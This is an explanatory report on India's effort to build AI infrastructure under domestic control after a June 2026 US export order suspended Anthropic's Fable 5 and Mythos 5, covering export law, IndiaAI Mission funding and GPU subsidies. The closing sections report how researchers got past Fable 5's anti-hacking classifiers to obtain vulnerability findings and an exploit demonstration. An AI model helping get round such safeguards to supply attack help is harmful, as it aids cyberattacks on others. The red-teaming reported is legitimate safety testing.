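# India's plan for domestically controlled AI infrastructure after the June 2026 US restriction on Anthropic models

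## What it means for a country to control its AI

On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic, an American AI company, to cut off every foreign national from its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic announced the same day that it was switching both models off for everyone (*Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, 2026). Within days of the order, which the US later withdrew, news outlets reported that India's government was preparing a strategy for AI infrastructure under Indian control.

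Indian officials and companies call this aim "sovereign AI", a term that has no official Indian definition and whose meaning is disputed. Domestic control is a narrower idea that is easier to test. It means that Indian institutions can run, inspect, change and replace a system without a foreign party's permission. A country can control some parts of an AI service and not others, so it helps to assess each part separately.

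### The layers of an AI service

The lowest layer is the chip. Developers train and run most AI models on graphics processing units (GPUs), and call the capacity these chips supply "compute". India's government is assembling a public pool of more than 38,000 GPUs for startups and researchers. Most of the hardware comes from Nvidia, according to Business Today, and some processors come from AMD and Intel. All three companies are American.

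The US government probably could not turn those chips off overnight. Neil Shah of the research firm Counterpoint told the magazine that contracts protect installed GPUs, though he would not entirely rule out restrictions delivered through software. *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (Tang, 2026) describes a US Senate proposal to have the Commerce Department track AI chips and keep them out of unauthorised regions, but tracking a chip does not disable it. Another analyst, Pareekh Jain, saw the greater danger in losing future chips, model updates and technical support. That seems right, because Washington can stop a shipment with a letter but would find it much harder to reach a GPU already installed in Mumbai. Without new chips, the installed GPUs would keep working but fall further behind each year.

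Chips need a data centre, a building with power, cooling and network links, and the power to shut down one in India is mostly local. The electricity company can cut the supply, the operator can lock a customer out, and Indian authorities have legal power over both. If the operator is foreign, its home government can also give orders to the parent company. Legal independence does not protect a data centre from a weak grid or other physical failures, and TechRepublic's *India's Sovereign AI Push Runs Into US Model Access Limits* (2026) lists reliable power and cooling among the requirements for sovereign AI.

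Cloud software runs on top of the hardware, sharing out GPUs among users, storing their data and checking who may log in. A cloud company can suspend a customer's account from another continent. The programming tools used to build models create a slower kind of dependence. Sarvam AI, a Bengaluru company with government backing, trained its leading models with two Nvidia toolkits, Megatron-LM and NeMo. Nvidia publishes the code of both, so copies already in India would keep working without Nvidia's help. But once a team has built deeply around such tools, Sanchit Vir Gogia of Greyhound Research told Business Today, replacing them becomes "slow, costly and operationally risky".

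Another component is the model weights, the numbers that training produces. Rozenshtein (2026) writes in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that there are billions of them, and that anyone who has them and enough compute can run the model independently. Whoever runs the only copy can stop serving it at once, but nobody can easily recall a copy from someone else's disk.

The top layer is the application, the program that a clerk or a customer uses. Its owner can switch it off, and so, in effect, can anyone who controls a layer it depends on. An Indian company may own all of an application's code and still lose the service if the foreign model behind it becomes unavailable.

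### One bank and its document assistant

A hypothetical Indian bank has written its own assistant, which staff use to read loan agreements, pick out the repayment terms and flag missing pages. The bank still has to obtain the AI model that the assistant runs on.

API access is the simplest option. The application sends each document over the internet to a model on machines that the provider controls, and the model returns text. The bank buys no GPUs and can use a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time. But the weights stay on the provider's servers, so the bank can't run the model without the provider. The bank also accepts the provider's terms on data. Anthropic, for example, required Fable 5 customers to let it keep their data for 30 days to investigate misuse.

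Suppose the assistant ran on Fable 5 in June. The US letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on a Friday in Washington (2:51 a.m. on Saturday in India), and the company pulled the models within hours. On Monday the loan desk would have had no assistant. The bank could have switched to another Anthropic model, since the order didn't cover the others, but switching takes work. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, advised companies to check their data-handling restrictions, validation procedures and sector rules before sending work to a substitute. Companies also had to find out which of their systems used the suspended models. Some integrations adopt a provider's latest model automatically, so a bank might have depended on Fable 5 without anyone there choosing it.

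The bank could instead use an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters it can download and run on its own machines. Loan agreements could then stay on the bank's premises, and its copy of the model would keep working even if the developer or the developer's government later withdrew the model. The bank's engineers could test that copy, train it further on Indian contracts, and keep one exact version for as long as the auditors wanted. But the bank would have to find GPUs, hire people to run them and fix its own faults, and it would have no claim on the next version. If it ran the model on GPUs rented from an American cloud company, it could still lose access to them if its account were suspended.

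The bank's loss of quality would depend on the task. TechRepublic judges that open-weight models can reduce dependence on proprietary American systems for many commercial and government uses, especially where local languages and specialised data matter. It also judges that India has fewer proven alternatives of its own for advanced coding, scientific work and frontier cybersecurity. Reading loan agreements is one of the easier tasks. Searching the bank's payment software for undiscovered flaws may well not be, so the bank's security team would probably miss a frontier model more than its loan desk would.

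Training a model in India, unlike downloading a foreign one, would give the country a developer that is within reach of Indian courts and knows how to train a successor. That developer would choose the training data and could give Indian languages more weight. It would still need chips, and Sarvam trained its leading models on thousands of imported H100s, a type of Nvidia GPU. If American exports ended, Sarvam's existing models would keep running, but it might not be able to train the next, larger one. Training a model in India also would not by itself give the bank control. If the developer offered the model only through an API, the bank would again hold no weights and would depend on someone else's servers in Bengaluru.

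The bank would therefore do more to keep its loan desk open next month by moving from an API to local weights than by moving from foreign weights to Indian ones. Training models in India matters in the longer term, once the downloaded model is outdated and if foreign developers stop releasing better ones.

### How export controls reach the internet

An export control requires a company to get a licence from its government before it sends certain goods or knowledge abroad. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decides on these licences under the Export Administration Regulations. A licence requirement has the same effect as a ban until BIS grants the licence, though it is formally less restrictive. BIS can impose the requirement on a single company through an "is informed" letter, which takes effect immediately and without public consultation.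 It had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China before it sent one to Anthropic.

US export controls can also apply outside the United States. A US licence can be needed to transfer a controlled item between two parties inside one foreign country, or to re-export it, which means sending it from one foreign country to another. Tang reports, for example, that Singapore has investigated servers that a company shipped through its territory to Malaysia and that may then have gone somewhere else.

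Since 19 November 2026, a data centre anywhere in the world has needed a US licence before it starts using advanced American chips to supply large amounts of compute to companies headquartered in China or certain other countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) sets out this rule, and Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is roughly 760 H100s. An Indian operator that has already bought and installed its GPUs therefore still faces American conditions on whom it may serve. The same rule requires licences for shipments of these chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. India is not on that list, though the US Commerce Secretary may add countries to it.

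If a company in California shows controlled technology to an Indian engineer on a work visa, US law treats the disclosure as an export to India, called a "deemed export", even though the technology never leaves the United States. The rule exempts US citizens, permanent residents and people with certain protected status, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *What is a deemed export?*

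These rules fit an online AI model badly. The Code of Federal Regulations (*15 C.F.R. § 734.13*) defines an export, in relevant part, as a shipment or transmission out of the United States, or as the release of technology or source code to a foreign person inside it. Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026) points out that this definition was designed around physical shipments and equipment on the owner's premises. When cloud computing arrived, BIS mostly read the definition narrowly. In 2014 it advised that a company could let foreign customers use software in the cloud without exporting it, as long as they did not download it. On that reading, the bank in the example imports nothing from America when it sends a loan agreement to a server there and gets an answer back, because the model stays where it was.

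The June letter treated access itself as something BIS could license, which Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls novel. Rozenshtein distinguishes three things such a control might cover. Weights are the clearest case of "technology", but controlling them would barely affect ordinary users, who never receive them, though it would affect the AI company's foreign employees. Outputs do reach users, but whether they count as technology is more debatable. The regulations define technology as information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, so an answer that helps someone build a cyberweapon might qualify. The broadest control would cover any use of the running model, whatever the user asked.

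To defend that last version, the government has to argue that using a model comes close to obtaining it. The argument has some merit, because a rival can send a model a vast number of questions and train its own model on the answers, a technique called distillation. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* responds that the deemed-export rule does not cover object code, the form of a program that a computer executes, even though a patient engineer can partly reconstruct the human-readable source code from it. If the possibility of laborious extraction does not make object code a controlled release, it is hard to see why it should make a chatbot's replies one.

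The sceptics have the stronger case under the existing texts. The US House of Representatives evidently saw a gap too, since in January 2026 it voted 369 to 22 for the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS authority over remote use. The bill was still in a Senate committee in March. The November rule then narrowed the old cloud exemption for large-scale compute without abolishing it, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). It also removed the AI model weights entry, which the Biden administration had created and the government never enforced, from the US control list.

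Little of this should reassure a foreign customer. Anthropic disagreed with the June order but obeyed it the same evening. Even if a court eventually finds that such a letter exceeds the government's powers, by then the bank will have spent weeks without its model or replaced it.

### Who decides in Delhi

India's response involved several offices with quite different powers. In June, the government asked NITI Aayog, its policy advisory body, to find the gaps in India's AI infrastructure. This was a request for advice. NITI Aayog runs a few schemes, such as the Atal Innovation Mission for schools and startups, but it does not run the central government's AI programme.

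The Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) runs the central government's AI programme, the IndiaAI Mission, which pays for public compute and supports Indian models. MeitY allocates subsidised compute in GPU-hours. A GPU-hour is one GPU working for one hour, so a startup that uses 100 GPUs for a day uses 2,400 GPU-hours.

The Union Cabinet, made up of the prime minister and senior ministers, must approve large programmes. The Finance Ministry then decides how much each annual budget proposes for them, and Parliament votes on it. The sum the Cabinet approves is therefore a limit on several years of spending, and a ministry may spend much less.

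Indian budgets use the units lakh (100,000) and crore (10 million). The outlay approved for the IndiaAI Mission in March 2024 was ₹10,372 crore, or 103.72 billion rupees. That is about $1.1 billion at 92.97 rupees to the dollar, the closing rate for 3 December 2026 given in Nagaland Post's *Rupee falls 2 paise to close at 92.97 against US dollar* (2026).

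## India's AI programme before the cut-off, 2018 to May 2026

For most of the eight years before the June order, Indian AI policy aimed to get people to use AI. Concern about who controlled the technology came later and was less settled.

In the 2018 budget speech, the Finance Minister asked NITI Aayog to design a national AI programme. The agency published a discussion paper, *National Strategy for Artificial Intelligence* (2018), with the slogan "AI for All". It chose five fields where it thought AI would do the most social good: healthcare, agriculture, education, cities and transport. In farming, for example, it doubted that private companies would invest enough, so it wanted the government to lead. It also asked for centres of basic and applied research, shared computing facilities and a marketplace for data and models, but deliberately did not cover what the programme would cost or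 how to carry it out.

NITI Aayog wanted India to exploit a "late-movers' advantage" by adapting what others had invented while building up its own research, since the country was some way from producing pioneering AI. The paper lists five barriers to this plan, including scarce expertise, poor access to data and high costs, but does not list dependence on foreign suppliers.

That dependence is the main concern of Atmanirbhar Bharat ("self-reliant India"), the doctrine that Prime Minister Narendra Modi launched in 2020. According to Panday and Samdub's *Promises and Pitfalls of India's AI Industrial Policy*, the government believes that prosperity and national security require India to rely less on other countries. For AI, this meant more than $10 billion in incentives for chip manufacturing, encouragement for cloud companies to build data centres in India, and perhaps a large public purchase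 of GPUs. In late 2023 Rajeev Chandrasekhar, then junior minister for information technology, said that India must have "our own sovereign AI" and that an AI industry driven by Google, Meta and Indian startups would not be enough.

An app that gives farmers good advice in Marathi by calling an American model is a success under AI for All, but advocates of self-reliance would see it as another service that a foreign government could switch off.

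Panday and Samdub doubted that India could deliver self-reliance soon. By early 2024 the chip incentives had not produced any fabrication plants, and the plants under discussion would make older kinds of chip, not GPUs. The government's AI supercomputer, AIRAWAT, was only partly self-reliant. The government housed it in a public facility in Pune to avoid relying on Amazon or Microsoft, but it used 656 Nvidia GPUs.

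### The IndiaAI Mission

The Cabinet approved the five-year IndiaAI Mission on 7 March 2024. PMIndia's announcement, *Cabinet approves ambitious IndiaAI mission to strengthen the AI innovation ecosystem*, combined two aims, to use AI for social good and to "ensure the tech sovereignty of India". MeitY's *Progress of IndiaAI Mission* (2024), an answer to Parliament, shows how the ministry divided the Mission's funding among seven parts.

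| Part | Purpose | ₹ crore | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute Capacity | At least 10,000 GPUs for startups and researchers | 4,563.36 | 44.0% |
| Innovation Centre | Indian large models, including models for particular sectors | 1,971.37 | 19.0% |
| Startup Financing | Capital for AI startups | 1,942.50 | 18.7% |
| FutureSkills | Degree courses, fellowships and training labs | 882.94 | 8.5% |
| Application Development | AI tools for problems that ministries and states put forward | 689.05 | 6.6% |
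| Datasets Platform | Access to non-personal data | 199.55 | 1.9% |
| Safe & Trusted AI | Tools and guidelines for responsible use | 20.46 | 0.2% |
| Overheads and contingency | | 102.69 | 1.0% |

Compute received more than twenty times as much funding as data. The safety budget of about $2.2 million over five years had to cover eight research projects on subjects such as bias, privacy and auditing.

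### How subsidised compute works

Private companies own the GPUs and rent them out at prices the government has negotiated. The government pays part of each approved user's bill.

MeitY began in August 2024 by inviting companies to join an approved panel of suppliers, a process Indian officials call empanelment. According to the National e-Governance Division (2025), 19 companies applied, 13 presented to a technical committee, and ten qualified to have their price bids opened in January 2025. Jio Platforms, Tata Communications and the data-centre company Yotta were among the ten.

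The lowest bid for each type of chip sets its price. Grover (2025) explains in *Locuz, Jio to get headstart in supplying GPUs* that the lowest bidder supplies first, and other companies on the panel follow once its capacity runs out. By March 2025, companies had offered 14,517 GPUs at the lowest rates, according to a ministerial answer in the Rajya Sabha (2025), the upper house of Parliament.

MeitY's *Current Status of AI Hardware Infrastructure* (2025) gives the average rate as ₹115.85 per GPU-hour, or ₹150 for the more powerful chips. The Press Information Bureau, the government's press office, listed winning bids of ₹50 an hour for a small Nvidia L4 and ₹170 for an H100, or ₹130 for an H100 reserved for a year. In March 2026, IndiaAI's *Ready Reckoner for Compute Users* (2026) priced H100s in groups of eight at ₹153 an hour each, and a newer B200 at ₹323.

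The government then pays up to 40% of the bill. The IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, factored in this subsidy to arrive at the much-repeated price of ₹67 an hour, which Daily Excelsior's *GPUs will be available at Rs 67/hr on IndiaAI compute portal* reported when the online portal opened. Outlook Business' *Govt Offers 100% Subsidy under IndiaAI Mission to Start-ups* quotes an unnamed person close to the scheme as saying that the government covers the entire compute cost for companies training large general-purpose models.

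To get the subsidy, a user registers on the portal with a government digital identity, and an official checks the user's eligibility. IndiaAI, the division that runs the Mission, accepts researchers who have at least five papers with five or more citations each, or who meet one of two other publication tests. A startup needs official recognition, experience in AI, and either ₹50 lakh in annual revenue or ₹1 crore in funding. The user then submits a project proposal with an estimate of the hardware needed. The portal automatically approves requests for fewer than 5,000 GPU-hours. Larger requests go to a committee, which publishes its decisions on the 10th of the following month.

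A startup that wants eight H100s for 30 days needs 5,760 GPU-hours. That is just enough to send its request to the committee, so it waits two to six weeks, depending on when in the month it applied. At the March 2026 price, the GPU time costs about ₹8.8 lakh. With the full 40% subsidy, the government pays ₹3.5 lakh and the startup pays the supplier the remaining ₹5.3 lakh (roughly $5,700). It must start within 30 days or the approval lapses.

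The rates are low, but official comparisons exaggerate the discount. The Press Information Bureau's list shows an 88% discount on a group of eight H100s because it puts the group's market price at ₹11,208 an hour. The same list gives a market price of ₹480 for a single H100. At that price, eight would cost ₹3,840 and the discount would be 65%. Vaishnaw compared the ₹115.85 average with a global rate of about ₹259, according to Outlook Business' *AI Compute In India To Cost Less Than Half Of Global Rates*, but the Indian average includes cheap chips like the L4. Even so, an H100 at ₹170 was a third below that global rate before any subsidy.

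This arrangement gives Indian suppliers possession of the GPUs, and so more control than an API customer has. But the chips are American, and the price list also includes Trainium and Inferentia, which Amazon designs and rents out through its own cloud. The Indian company offering those two was presumably reselling Amazon's service, so a startup that chose them could lose access if Amazon suspended the reseller.

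The pool was also underused. Takshashila Institution's *Democratising Compute in India* (2026) counted just over 300 users in February 2026, with well under half of the GPUs in use, and suggested that slow approvals might be the reason. Takshashila, a policy research centre in Bengaluru, would rather give startups vouchers to spend with any cloud company that meets common technical standards, and require them to publish the models and data they make. Vouchers would be faster, but they might send public money to Amazon and Microsoft, which Takshashila mentions as possible suppliers, and so leave more Indian work subject to foreign restrictions. Slow approvals may also not fully explain the low use, since India may have had too few teams able to use thousands of GPUs.

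### Talent, data and research

Suri (2025) argued in *The Missing Pieces in India's AI Puzzle*, a paper for the think tank Carnegie India, that the government was concentrating on chips and, to some extent, Indian-language models, while neglecting the people, data and research that would make them useful.

India has a very large number of software developers but few leading AI researchers. In 2019 nearly all of its top AI researchers went to work abroad. By 2022 almost 20% were staying, which Suri takes as a sign that the government can slow the loss. Suri proposed training researchers at 25 to 30 universities and paying internationally competitive salaries at four to six well-funded research centres.

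Indians produce enormous amounts of data, but much of it sits with foreign technology companies or in separate government departments. Text in Indian languages is especially scarce. Even Sarvam, which had funding, had to train its models partly on synthetic data, which is text written by other AI models. Suri doubted that the Mission's single government-run data platform could solve this and wanted several competing data marketplaces alongside it.

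India spent about 0.6% of GDP on research of all kinds, against 3 to 4% in countries that lead in innovation. The government had set aside ₹990 crore over five years for three AI centres of excellence, roughly $7 million a year for each. India ranked fourth in the world for AI publications between 2010 and 2019 but fifteenth for citations. It ranked eighth for AI patents over a longer period, but patents are a poor guide to research quality in India because, as Suri concedes, they are expensive and slow to defend in court. The citation ranking and the loss of researchers are better evidence than total research spending, and both point to a shortage of people who could build a replacement if a foreign model became unavailable.

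### Build large models or apply foreign ones?

Nandan Nilekani, who co-founded the IT services company Infosys and led the creation of Aadhaar, India's digital identity system, thought India should not try to compete in building large language models (LLMs), the type of AI behind chatbots. "Our goal should not be to build one more LLM", he told an audience at a Meta event in October 2024, according to Infinity Compliance's *‘Let the big boys in the Valley do it’*. In his view, Silicon Valley could spend the billions, and Indians would use its models to generate training data, then quickly build small models for Indian needs. Inc42's *India Needs To Prioritise Citizen-First AI Models, Says Nandan Nilekani* reports that he said at another event that India was "not in the arms race" and should put AI in people's hands.

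The funding gap supports Nilekani's position. Waslekar, Futehally and Kutty (2026), in a report for the Indian think tank Strategic Foresight Group, estimate that India might raise about $20 billion for AI and related technologies from public and private sources over several years. They put the American figure at around $1,000 billion and the Chinese figure at $350 billion. These estimates are rough, and the Indian private share comes from informal conversations, but no plausible correction would close the fiftyfold gap with the United States. Waslekar and colleagues nonetheless want India to be more than the "use case capital" of the world. They recommend doubling the GPU pool by 2028 and directing AI towards scientific discovery and national security.

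Opponents disputed Nilekani's view on several grounds. The Outlook Business opinion article *Why India Must Build Its Own Language Models* argued that a useful model takes ingenuity more than endless money. Even Tanuj Bhojwani, who headed People+AI, a group that had co-hosted one of Nilekani's speeches, worried about prices. In Outlook Business' *Changemakers 2024*, Bhojwani predicted that American companies would eventually raise prices to recover their costs, charge in dollars, and bundle their models with cloud services so that customers had to pay for both.

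Vivek Raghavan, who founded Sarvam with Pratyush Kumar, argued in February 2026 that India must understand AI "from the foundational level" or become a "digital colony", according to NewsDrum's *India must build its own AI tech* (2026). On this view, India needs to train models partly so that its engineers learn from doing it. Raghavan had a commercial interest in the question because the government was subsidising Sarvam's compute. Infosys had one too, since it makes money by applying technology, much of it foreign, for clients.

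It is unclear from Nilekani's reported remarks whether he thinks Indians should download foreign models or use them through an API. If they download models such as Meta's Llama, the plan is much safer than the phrase "digital colony" implies, at least while foreign companies keep releasing good models for download.

The columnist T.K. Arun came closest to predicting the events of June. He wrote *Trump, Anthropic and the Lesson for India* in March 2026, just after the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk for refusing to let the military use its models without restrictions. Arun (2026) warned that the US government could override AI companies' contracts with foreign customers, and might cut off India's strategic use of American AI if Delhi defied it. He wanted a state-owned company to build models for national security, because private Indian companies spent too little on research.

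Arun also ruled out open-weight models, including Chinese ones, although overriding a contract would not disable a downloaded copy. An army may have other reasons to avoid Chinese weights, such as hidden flaws, but Arun doesn't give any. In the column, Arun also understates what private companies had done, crediting Sarvam with a model of 2 billion parameters when it had launched one with 105 billion the month before.

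### The summit and the Budget of February 2026

Sarvam launched that model at the India AI Impact Summit in Delhi, where Raghavan also gave the "digital colony" warning. *If we're not ambitious, we'll only build small things*, in Outlook Business, quotes Raghavan as saying the aim was to show that Indians could build world-class models. A day before the warning, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had appeared on stage with Nilekani. *In India, Language Is AI's Next Infrastructure Challenge*, in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, reports that they discussed language because Anthropic had just improved its Sonnet 4.6 model in ten Indian languages. Amodei acknowledged that models do best in the languages they train on most, and that India has many smaller languages. Still, as American models improve in Hindi or Tamil, the case for training Indian models depends less on language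 and more on control.

The Budget, presented earlier that month, gave the IndiaAI Mission ₹1,000 crore for the financial year starting in April 2026. That was half of the initial budget for 2025–26, but more than the Mission was expected to spend in 2025–26. The figures below come from Takshashila Institution's *India AI Mission* (2026), except the 2024–25 budget and its revision, which come from Outlook Business' *IndiaAI Mission Sees Rs 2,000 Crore Allocation in Union Budget*.

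| Financial year | Initial budget (₹ crore) | Revised estimate (₹ crore) | Actual spending (₹ crore) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024–25 | 552 | 173 | 19.24 |
| 2025–26 | 2,000 | 800 | Not yet known |
| 2026–27 | 1,000 | Not yet known | Not yet known |

If the ministry spends all the money in the latest two estimates, it will have used about 18% of the Mission's outlay after three of its five years. Takshashila also reports compute subsidies of more than ₹1,100 crore, over 85% of them for Indian generative models. That is more than the whole Mission would have spent by March 2026, so it probably includes awards the government had approved but not yet paid.

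The Budget set aside far more money, ₹20,000 crore, for the Research, Development and Innovation scheme, which makes cheap long-term loans to private companies and may invest in startups. AI is one of several eligible fields, along with energy, biotechnology and quantum computing. The scheme could help with the research gap that Suri described, but the government had budgeted the same amount a year earlier and then cut the estimate to ₹3,000 crore.

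The longest-lasting measure was a tax holiday. Until 2047, foreign cloud companies pay no Indian tax on income from cloud services they deliver through data centres in India (Lakshmi T, *Explained*, Daily Pioneer, 2026). Takshashila expected the data-centre tax cuts to raise demand much more than the Mission's subsidies would.

The tax holiday rewards companies for putting servers in India, whoever owns them. It should bring buildings, power connections and jobs, and it may help Indian data-centre operators that rent space to foreign companies. But an American company that runs its cloud from Mumbai is still subject to US government orders, and the tax break helps it win Indian customers. The tax holiday is therefore a weak step towards domestic control and may even hinder it. The Budget speech gave little sign that control was the priority. Takshashila found 11 mentions of AI in the speech,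 all about uses such as farming, education and accessibility.

### How much India relied on American models

Some Indian AI products may have depended on American ones. When the ride-hailing company Ola launched Krutrim, which it promoted as India's first "full-stack" AI, reports suggested that it might be repackaging OpenAI's API, as Panday and Samdub note. The suspicion arose because Krutrim's output named OpenAI as its creator. This is suggestive but not conclusive, since a model trained on text from ChatGPT could produce the same output.

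Anthropic had been expanding in India for months before the cut-off. It opened an office in Bengaluru, its second in Asia after Tokyo. It announced Irina Ghose as managing director for India in January 2026 and Amlan Mohanty as head of policy there in April. It also had an agreement with Tata Consultancy Services (TCS), India's largest IT services company, which builds and runs systems for other businesses. If TCS used Anthropic's models in that work, a cut-off could affect clients that had never dealt with Anthropic.

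Lakshmi T puts India at 5.8% of Anthropic's customer base in 2025, a figure that counts each customer once regardless of size. India also ranks as Anthropic's second-largest market by consumption, which measures how much each country uses the company's models. Both can be true, because a country with a share of around 6% can easily rank second if the United States accounts for a large share and the rest is spread over many countries. Heavy use by a few Indian companies would raise India's consumption further.

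Both figures describe how much India matters to Anthropic, but India's exposure depends on how much of the AI work in Indian banks, software companies and government offices runs on Anthropic's models, and how quickly those users could switch. A few customers could matter a great deal if they included the companies that write software for many other organisations.

By August 2026 Anthropic was serving Indian customers through rented capacity in Amazon's Indian data centres. Lakshmi T points out that this helps with rules such as the Reserve Bank of India's requirement that companies store payment data only in India. A bank can then keep its data in India while using Claude, but it can't keep Claude running if Anthropic has to withdraw it.

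## The US order of 12 June 2026 and its withdrawal

Anthropic had to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5 three days after launching them on 9 June. They are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public with strong filters against misuse, especially hacking. It offered Mythos 5, which has fewer filters, only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, a programme that gives selected companies and agencies access to Mythos models for cyber defence. Some partners had been using an earlier version, Mythos Preview, since April. According to MacRumors' *Anthropic Launches Claude Fable 5, Its First Public Mythos-Class Model* (2026), Apple was among them, and the new models cost less than half as much as Mythos Preview.

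Anthropic wrote that before Fable 5's release, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and several private groups had spent thousands of hours trying to defeat its safeguards. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had approved the launch, which would mean it changed its mind within three days.

### The Commerce Department's letter

The order was a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. It required the company to obtain a licence before exporting either model, re-exporting it, or transferring it within a foreign country. According to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), Lutnick wrote that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might deploy the models. He threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" if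 Anthropic did not comply.

The licence requirement applied to every country and to foreign nationals wherever they lived. An Indian engineer on a work visa in Seattle lost the right to use Fable 5, as did one in Bengaluru, because the letter treated access inside the United States as a deemed export. According to Harvard Law Review, the letter's definition of "foreign" also included organisations incorporated abroad. An Indian bank would presumably have counted as foreign even if the employee using the model was American.

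Anthropic's foreign employees also lost access. Rozenshtein thought this might be counterproductive, since it could keep out some of the researchers Anthropic needed to fix the problem that worried the government.

### Why a rule about foreigners stopped everyone

Anthropic later said in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it shut down access worldwide because the order took effect immediately and it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. An online service can estimate a user's location from an internet address or a billing record, and many services use this data to block whole countries. But neither shows the user's nationality, so blocking India would not have stopped an engineer in Seattle with an Indian passport from using the models.

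Business customers made the problem harder. When a company builds Fable 5 into its own software, requests reach Anthropic from the company's account, and Anthropic may not know who wrote them. Greenberg Traurig warned that the rule could extend to foreign employees who used the models indirectly, through internal tools or automated systems. Every American customer with foreign staff would have had to identify which users were foreign before Anthropic could safely serve it.

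With criminal penalties possible, Anthropic disabled both models for all customers within hours. Its other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available.

### The legal power behind the order

Mayer Brown confirms that the order was an "is informed" letter, which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can send to a single company, and identifies two legal grounds for it. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows the Commerce Department to place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power before. The other is a regulation that lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that a product will reach military intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia.

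Greenberg Traurig called the order the first known US use of export controls to regulate a particular frontier AI model on national security grounds. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) explains that earlier letters of this kind concerned chips and chipmaking equipment for specific customers in China. The Biden administration's unenforced rule on model weights would have covered a class of models rather than a particular one. The qualifier "known" is needed because BIS sends such letters privately. Outsiders learned the details of this one only after Reuters saw a copy on 15 June and Bloomberg published it the next day.

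The order's second legal ground was a regulation written with Chinese and Russian spies in mind, which poorly fits an order so broad that a hospital in Chennai lost Fable 5. Mayer Brown accepts that concern about foreign military intelligence had a factual basis, given what the models could reportedly do in a cyberattack. But it found no precedent for using that concern to require licences for every foreign person in the world.

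The order's legal basis had other weaknesses besides the doubt about whether using a model over the internet is an export. The letter did not identify any controlled product that the models were necessary to develop, produce or use. Harvard Law Review adds that the regulations exempt software already in wide circulation, which gave Anthropic a plausible defence for Fable 5. It also concludes that sanctions law would have been an even weaker basis, partly because Congress has barred the president from using that law to restrict "informational materials".

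A customer, rather than Anthropic, took these arguments to court. The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026) reported that Legion LegalTech, a litigation technology startup with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June in federal court in Washington. The company argued, among other things, that the order exceeded the government's authority under the statute. The government withdrew the controls a week later, which allowed it to argue that the court had nothing left to decide.

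### The dispute over the safeguards

The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, show how to exploit one. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, gave the administration's account. As Rozenshtein summarises it, officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and used export controls as a last resort when the company refused. Sacks accused Anthropic of putting a consumer product ahead of safety. A senior official quoted in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026) also blamed the company's response to the warning.

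This account is more credible because Amazon, which is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies it with compute, had little obvious reason to exaggerate a fault in Anthropic's product.

Anthropic replied that the finding was narrow. Fable 5's safeguards include classifiers, smaller AI systems that check each exchange and block it if it looks like help with a cyberattack. Anthropic had set them to block many harmless requests too, to leave a safety margin. In its view, the Amazon researchers had obtained routine defensive work that fell within this margin, without reaching the abilities that made Mythos 5 dangerous. No tester had found a "universal jailbreak", a method that unlocks a range of harmful abilities at once.

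Anthropic also ran the Amazon researchers' examples on other models. Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 all found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, including its own small Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the single exploit demonstration. The Kimi result is the most damaging to the government's case, because cutting off Fable 5 could not deny Chinese intelligence an ability that it could get from a Chinese company's model.

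Anthropic had an obvious interest in these results, but other researchers with the same report could repeat the tests, and the government published nothing to contradict them. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, including some from Nvidia and Adobe, signed an open letter asking Lutnick to lift the restrictions. The tests don't rule out the possibility that someone who finds a small gap in a model's safeguards may go on to find a larger one, and Anthropic itself expects that somebody will eventually discover a universal jailbreak. That concern was a much stronger reason to press the company for a quick repair than to cut off all foreigners.

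Anthropic also objected to the process. It agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a legal process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". The letter it received gave no details of the security concern, and up to that point the company had received only verbal evidence. It argued that AI companies could hardly release anything if the government recalled every model with a narrow flaw of this kind.

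Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, defended the decision before a House committee in July. S&P Global (2026) reports that he testified the order was based on the government's "evaluation of the risks" and not on a phone call, referring to reports that Amazon's chief executive had contacted the White House. Kessler said the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a testing body within the Commerce Department, does such assessments. According to Anthropic, the center's researchers tested the original and later safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. Kessler also confirmed that other departments had not formally reviewed the letter, and said the law did not require them to.

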